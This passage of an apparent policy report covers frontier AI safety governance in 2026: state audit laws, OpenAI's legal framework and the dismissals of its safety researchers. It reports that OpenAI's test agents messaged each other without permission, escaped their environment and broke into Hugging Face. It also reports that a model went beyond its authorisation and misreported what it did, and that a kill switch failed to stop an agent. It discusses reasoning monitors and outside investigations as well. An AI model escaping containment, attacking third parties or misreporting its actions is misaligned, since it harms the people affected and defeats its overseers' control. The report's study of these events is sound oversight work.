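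Illinois requires the first audits from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer becomes large enough to be covered, whichever is later. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor must be able to see everything reasonably necessary, including material the developer removed from its public documents. The law also sets conditions for the auditor's independence. The developer must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

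An auditor could discover that staff skipped a test or that a committee never met, so the law firm Cooley (2026) is partly right to see the audits as a move from making companies document their processes to making them show that the processes work. But the audit report has to address whether the developer substantially complied. Like Anthropic's yearly procedural review, it could therefore miss means–ends decoupling, where a company follows its procedures but they don't achieve their purpose. Schuett wants internal auditors to have a wider job that includes questioning the tests themselves.

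Other governments are considering similar measures. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that Virginia has told officials to study the use of independent verification organisations. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", would have the federal government license them.

### OpenAI's practice in legal form

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026, to explain how its practices fit the new laws. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach, which in places goes further than the law requires.

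OpenAI designates the new document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its safety framework under California law. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, such as the rule on halting development of a Critical model, it could argue that it had not violated the legally binding framework. The state might reply that the new document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of launch decisions. California's ban on misleading statements could also cover what OpenAI says in either document.

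The part on responsibility takes up less than a page. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for compliance in Europe. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. The document doesn't name a head of internal audit or an executive who monitors risk independently of research. OpenAI describes it as a public summary for European purposes, so the full version may be more specific. It is unclear how directors of an Irish subsidiary would stop a launch that the executives in San Francisco wanted.

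The document does give safety staff one formal right that the 2025 Preparedness Framework did not. The Head of Preparedness, the Safety Advisory Group, the Head of Safety Systems and several other senior staff may propose changes to the document. But OpenAI's lawyers oversee the process and determine which changes the law requires. Two months later, the head of safety systems was leaving and OpenAI was reorganising the Preparedness work. The right to propose changes came with the positions, and the document did not require OpenAI to keep those positions filled.

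The new laws also seem to have changed which risks OpenAI covers. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but its legal document includes "harmful manipulation", one of the risks that the European Code requires signatories to assess. The document also counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe harm, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. Staff who worry about manipulation can now cite a legal document that covers it. Yet OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", sets no detailed risk levels for it, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

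### Paperwork or leverage

Edelman's work on employment law suggests that companies will respond to vague duties by producing documents, and that regulators will accept the documents as compliance. OpenAI's page on responsibility fits the first part of that prediction, as does the vaguer wording on release decisions in Google DeepMind's framework of April 2026, published a few months after California began to penalise companies for breaking their own frameworks. However, Google DeepMind may have had other reasons for the change, and Meta's framework became more specific in the same month. We don't yet know whether regulators will accept such documents, because no regulator appears to have penalised a developer over its internal organisation.

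On the opposing view, even a weak law helps safety staff win arguments. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed ethics staff who often got changes made once a lawyer agreed that regulation required them. A tester at a frontier developer can now say that launching without the promised review would be illegal. She no longer has to prove that the model is dangerous if she can show that the company hasn't followed its published commitments.

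This kind of leverage depends on the company's lawyers, who decide what the law requires before any court does. A lawyer who agrees with the tester is a powerful ally, but one who thinks a paragraph about "internal governance" satisfies the law can end the discussion, and safety staff would struggle to dispute a legal opinion. Waldman found privacy staff in a similar position when technology companies placed them under lawyers.

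The precise duties therefore look more useful to safety staff than the general ones. An executive can't easily reinterpret a 72-hour deadline, a ban on retaliation, or the Code's condition that the monitoring executive must not run research. Terms such as "appropriate resources" and "internal governance practices" can be interpreted by the very people safety staff are trying to persuade. But precise duties don't guarantee results, as researchers found after Congress required large banks to appoint risk officers.

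### The White House pledge

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the commitment says each company should have four "layers of controls and audits": controls that monitor its models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports.

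This is close to the three lines model, with the outside auditor doing much of what Schuett wants internal auditors to do. In one respect, the pledge is more specific than SB 53, which does not require an internal team or a board committee. The signatories agreed to "empower" the internal team but did not specify what it could decide, who could dismiss its members, or whether it would be independent of research.

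Trump called the pledge "morally binding", but it has no legal weight and sets out what companies "should" do (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to using independent evaluators. The pledge was a bigger change for the administration, whose officials had distrusted many evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. That distrust could still affect which auditors companies feel able to choose.

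Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcement. An employee whose company ignored the pledge could embarrass the company but could not report a violation of law on that basis alone. The signatories did write that turning the steps into law later might make sense. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by early December a White House group called the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The deadline makes it easier to see which developers have complied, but it does not create a penalty for those that haven't.

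### Government evaluators inside the company

In the same week, two Democrats and one Republican in the House of Representatives published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would go much further. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues rank it among the strongest AI proposals so far, along with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

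Unlike a Responsible Scaling Officer, an evaluator paid by the government would not depend on the developer for a salary or promotion. The evaluator could also see a model while there was still time to change it. There is a precedent in the United States, where federal inspectors work permanently at nuclear power plants. Evaluators could still come to rely on the company's staff to explain its systems, and some might hope to work there later. Executives could also find informal ways to influence them, as Schuett warns they do with internal auditors.

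The draft could also strengthen the position of the company's own safety staff. California already protects covered employees who report a serious danger to a federal authority. If the evaluators counted as a federal authority, a covered tester could report such a danger, with the same protection, to someone in the same building who understood the model and did not answer to her boss.

That combination would depend on California's law staying in force. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the SAFE AI Act draft and its two main rivals in Congress would not override stronger state laws, but a bill Anthropic has proposed to lawmakers would override some, including in California. Under Anthropic's bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.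 Evaluators who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the department within 72 hours, and it could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. If the bill also overrode California's whistleblower rules without replacing them, safety staff would lose some of their protection, while outside evaluators would gain a route to court through the department.

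## OpenAI's safety staff in the crisis of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By December, OpenAI had twice paused its most advanced training, withheld a model it had planned to release, dismissed three well-known safety researchers and agreed to let outside assessors work inside the company. The dispute has left more public evidence than almost any other about safety staff, although most of it comes from people with a stake in the outcome.

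### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had its first warning more than six weeks before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet, though both should have been impossible. According to Not For Private Gain, on June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. Staff repaired it and restarted the tests three days later, and by July 11 the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

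OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the agents' messages or understand what they meant. It has not said which team saw the messages in May, or whether anyone on that team asked for a halt. Managers may have rejected a warning from safety staff, which would mean the staff lacked authority, or they may never have received one, which would mean the company had no reliable way to pass on what the staff knew.

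OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had used it mainly on the work it considered riskiest and not on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Instead, Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were responsible.

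### What METR was allowed to see

On July 29 OpenAI and METR agreed on an outside investigation. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. The investigators received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

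OpenAI at first supplied only about 285 records, chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. METR pointed out in its drafts that these were incomplete, and OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them a much larger set.

The agreement restricted METR to seven questions about the agents, such as what instructions they had and whether they hid their actions. It excluded the warnings from May, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack, but it concluded almost nothing about OpenAI as an organisation. It said that OpenAI's researchers had been forthcoming and that inviting outsiders so early set an excellent precedent. No outside investigator appears to have published findings on who knew about the earlier warnings or who decided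 to restart the tests.

METR had wanted a broader inquiry. The day before the agreement, it published a proposal that companies log such incidents and open the worst ones to deeper investigation (summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). It wanted investigators to ask whether an incident was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement with OpenAI did not cover any of this.

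OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR kept the right to describe the terms, and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. But it admitted that in some drafting decisions it had considered the risk that companies would stop inviting investigators. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and called for the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes.

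OpenAI released a 37-page technical report on August 26, the same day as METR's 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen it beforehand. OpenAI's report goes further on the company's organisation than METR's could. In it, OpenAI admits weaknesses in how staff escalated early warnings and promises clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it".

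### Two pauses and a shelved model

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, then reviewed each project before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, on models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research". Safety and alignment projects had priority for the new, more secure systems, whereas two years earlier the Superalignment team had struggled to get chips.

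OpenAI slowed work on Astra from August 7 because its Preparedness Framework required it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company does not seem to have attributed the other halts to any existing written rule, so they depended on what executives thought at the time.

The second pause came after a research model in training reached a public chatbot on September 20, although it should have had no internet access. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. It is unclear whether the alert was severe enough to trigger OpenAI's 30-minute rule from August. If it was, the staff had the authority to stop the run but used it late. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most powerful models until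 it had further safeguards.

On September 28 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model was less likely than earlier ones to give up on hard tasks. Jain described a trade-off, since a model that persists through obstacles may also do things the user never allowed. OpenAI planned to train the underlying model further and use it in later versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, so it did not lose its whole investment.

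In November OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements "slow the pace of model releases". A model must now pass a safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before it is released to the public. Safety staff can therefore object well before launch, when changes are easier to make. The Safety Advisory Group may review the results, and the board's Safety and Security Committee may oversee them.

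### Who made the decision

OpenAI does not appear to have said who decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Under its framework, executives make the final decision on launches. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported that the company's researchers raised the concerns, and the reasons Jain gave came from alignment tests. It therefore seems that safety staff identified the problem and executives accepted their assessment.

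Executives were also under heavy outside pressure. They were due at the White House the next day, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and Altman had called for the industry to slow down. Launching a model more deceptive than its predecessor would have been hard to defend then.

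Pressure alone doesn't explain the decision. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, when the Hugging Face attack was already public and the model carried the company's most serious cybersecurity label. Scrutiny had increased by late September, but the test results were also different. GPT-6 Astra had done better than its predecessor in tests based on the attack, while GPT-6.1 did worse than earlier models on honesty and staying within its instructions.

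OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. The ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed usually got their way when they could show that a change improved the product. But the timing was awkward for sales, because Anthropic launched a new model the same day and OpenAI's annual developer conference began the next day.

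Most likely, safety staff brought executives a bad result at a time when executives had unusually good reasons to listen. The decision is still evidence that the staff had influence, because without the tests executives would have had nothing to act on. It doesn't show that the staff could have stopped a launch that executives badly wanted. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the choice but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it.

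OpenAI has since used its pauses to argue for common rules. On December 1, Altman and Brockman proposed industry-wide standards that would require a company to prove its safeguards were adequate each time its models were about to pass a set level of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had paused at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. If competitors had to meet the same standard, safety staff would no longer face the objection that a delay only helps a rival.

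### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, OpenAI's Safety Transparency Lead, left in the autumn after more than three years at the company and published an essay in *The Atlantic* arguing that OpenAI's safety culture was broken. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he thought OpenAI made failures certain by dealing with problems only after they appeared. His examples included the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

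Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and learning from how people use them. He contrasted it with nuclear engineering and aviation, which add backup systems in case one fails, and wrote that AI laboratories work with "far less redundancy and rigor". He wanted the industry to bring in safety experts from such fields. He also wrote that he should have stayed and fought for a change in thinking, but that the pace inside the company made this nearly impossible.

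OpenAI's account supports part of Robinson's criticism, because the company did not extend its monitoring or clarify who could stop a run until after the attack. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits his criticism less well, since OpenAI found that problem in tests and acted before any customer used the model. Robinson could reply that only a public disaster made the company this careful.

### The dismissal of three researchers

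Around the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. Wang had publicly supported a petition asking the American government to slow AI development, which she said about 1,400 people had signed.

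Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes OpenAI's first statement, which said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that this meant sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Each researcher then gave a different account of why they were fired.

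Korbak wrote that a manager told him verbally he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026).

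Wang's case concerned an executive's email. UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, gives her version. She had received access to the account for recruiting work and asked the IT department to remove that access when she finished. She later accidentally opened a confidential message in a phone app and told the executive shortly afterwards.

On October 8 the three published an open letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and had dealt with outsiders in consultation with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They denied being the source of a news report about new OpenAI models whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They asked the company to keep its promise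 to admit outside assessors, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to let its researchers keep talking openly with the rest of the field. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces their statement. They said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the letter. They also said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and remained "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They agreed with the researchers about preserving the ability to monitor models.

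Both sides therefore say they want the same safety policies but disagree about what the three people did. OpenAI has not said publicly what information they mishandled, which policies they broke, or what the further breach was. It is also not known whether the company told the researchers about that breach, or who approved the dismissals. Associated Press (2026) noted that the reply gave no more detail about the cause than the first statement.

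OpenAI may have good reasons for saying little, such as employment law or the need to protect the information involved. A researcher who gave an outsider details of an unreleased model could do real damage, even with good intentions. But Wang's account describes the kind of honest mistake that OpenAI says it forgives, so either she left out something important or the company did not follow its own practice. At Google in 2020, data on how often other employees had broken the two-week rule helped outsiders judge the case against Gebru. Evidence about who else at OpenAI spoke freely to METR, and what happened to them, would help outsiders judge Wang's case in the same way.

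The main contact for an outside investigation says he lost his job over his contact with the investigators. Whatever the cause, the dismissals could make safety staff more hesitant to answer outside investigators' questions. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI cannot fix this just by saying that it welcomes criticism, because it would say so in any case. California's whistleblower law gives little reassurance, since it does not protect reports to outside evaluators.

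Safety staff can evidently influence a company's policy without having secure positions in it. In its proposal of December 1, OpenAI suggested that the first common safety threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor the models. Korbak and Balesni had been lead authors of an influential paper on this kind of monitoring, according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes.

### The promise to embed outside assessors

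Altman promised on September 12 that independent assessors would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table is based on the terms of those agreements as reported in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
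| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether the company would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a second, broader assessment is still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results on internal-only models |
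| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors can see material that outsiders rarely get, such as unreleased models and training data. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

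Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If someone outside an approved list of employees contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards exist for such assessments, that assessors may ask to speak to more people, and that the company expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

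The choice of subjects is a bigger weakness than the restrictions on confidential material, which are normal; employees can't read everything either. All four organisations study models, tests or monitoring tools, and Mowshowitz points out that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour than OpenAI accepted. An assessor who found another warning like the one in May might well report what the agents had done, but would have no mandate to find out which manager had heard about the warning.

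Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. By early December the agreements were in their first phase, and none of the assessors appears to have published a report under them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented the agreements as part of meeting its White House commitments and did not repeat the phrase "employee-like access".

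### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. It broke apart because the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the O-rings on earlier flights, which was not supposed to happen. They recorded the damage, analysed it and judged it acceptable, and the shuttle came back safely. At the next review, they already expected some erosion, so slightly worse damage seemed only a small change.

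Vaughan's term describes how people who repeatedly break a safety norm without a disaster come to see the practice as normal. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters argued that the O-rings might fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. By then the engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe, when NASA should have had to show that it was safe.

The people who approved the launch were experienced and believed it was safe. Vaughan's account does not require anyone to be reckless or dishonest. Her theory differs from policy–practice decoupling in that people who come to see deviance as normal also change their idea of what the rule requires. They can then follow every procedure and still approve something dangerous.

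*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI companies. It draws on *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft to describe four causes of the drift. Pressure to deliver makes safety work look like an obstacle. People take past success as proof of safety. Dividing work into separate teams keeps information from those who could act on it, which Vaughan called structural secrecy. The bodies that should check the organisation become too close to it, as when Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the American aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

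Barkett and colleagues argue that all four are present at frontier developers, which write, run and enforce their own safety frameworks. They recommend that companies answer every safety objection in writing, that safety staff report to people who aren't responsible for launch dates, and that nobody under pressure to launch be able to overrule those staff. OpenAI had moved in the opposite direction in July by putting safety and research under one vice-president.

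### Whether the analogy fits OpenAI

Events in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack closely match parts of the theory. Staff saw agents do things that should have been impossible, decided in June that they did not need to stop the test, and restarted it after the July crash. Not For Private Gain reports that one employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". This also looks like structural secrecy, because the people who dealt with the July crash did not understand what their colleagues had seen in May.

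But normalisation requires people to recognise a warning sign and then decide that it is acceptable. NASA's engineers did this openly over several years. OpenAI's warnings came within about six weeks, and the leaders who restarted the tests seem not to have understood them, which looks more like a failure to recognise danger than a gradual acceptance of it. The advice of June 27 is the best evidence for normalisation, though it would help to know what the staff who gave it had seen before.

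The theory also assumes a norm that people depart from. In NASA's design, the O-rings were not meant to erode. AI developers have few settled standards, and Barkett and colleagues think this makes the danger worse because whatever companies usually do becomes the baseline. That is plausible, but the lack of standards also makes the theory harder to test. If nobody has agreed how isolated a test environment must be, it is hard to say when a company has begun to tolerate too little isolation.

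Since July, OpenAI has mostly acted to counter the drift. Under the August rule on alerts, staff must show that an activity is safe for it to continue. The company also did not treat GPT-6 Astra's successful launch as proof that GPT-6.1 would be safe. But the slow response on September 20 came about a month after OpenAI announced the rule, and people may take such alerts less seriously after seeing dozens that led to nothing.

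Barkett and colleagues chose three organisations that failed, and acknowledge that they can't tell from such cases how often these conditions end in disaster. Many organisations face deadlines and divide work among separate teams without having a serious accident. The paper's evidence on AI companies comes from published sources, while Vaughan had the detailed records of an official investigation. Outsiders could test the theory on OpenAI if it published, for each serious alert, how long staff took to stop the activity and who allowed it to resume. If those times grew longer during a quiet year, that would be good evidence of normalisation.

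### What departing staff can show

Much of the public evidence about safety staff at OpenAI comes from people who have left. In May 2024 Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures among people known for their concerns about safety. One was Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as AI approached human ability. Two others had reportedly been fired over alleged leaks, so the dispute of October 2026 had a precedent.

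Such testimony is strongest when it contains facts that others can check. Leike said in 2024 that his team had struggled to get computing power, and about six people later told Kahn the same. Robinson's statement that the safety culture was broken is harder to test because it is a general judgement. He was well placed to know what OpenAI told the public about safety and what it left out, but his title doesn't show whether he was present when executives decided on a launch.

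Criticism from a former employee is more credible if they gave something up to make it. Kokotajlo gave up his equity to be free to criticise the company, so he is unlikely to have been exaggerating for gain. In May 2024, OpenAI dropped the terms that let it take back former employees' shares, as Altman confirmed in a post reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Since then, former employees have risked less by criticising the company, so outsiders should hear from more of them, but each statement is weaker evidence of conviction. People who were dismissed, such as Korbak, Balesni and Wang, also have reputations to defend.

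The number of departures is hard to interpret without knowing how many safety staff stayed and how many people typically leave companies in a fast-growing industry. People who won their arguments also have less reason to resign and write an essay about it. Mowshowitz observed that nobody still at OpenAI had commented on the dismissals, but they could have stayed silent because they were loyal, bound by confidentiality or afraid.

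Statements by current staff have the opposite bias. Jain's explanation of why GPT-6.1 Astra fell short came through the company, which had an interest in appearing careful. It is still useful because it describes specific failings that users and outside testers can look for in later models.

Sworn testimony and internal documents would be better than either. Musk's lawsuit has already produced Kolter's account of the two delays that the board's committee requested. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI, alleging about 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The state still has to prove these allegations. If the case goes ahead, lawyers may be able to question witnesses under oath about who saw the warnings in May, and the company may have to produce what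 those people wrote at the time.
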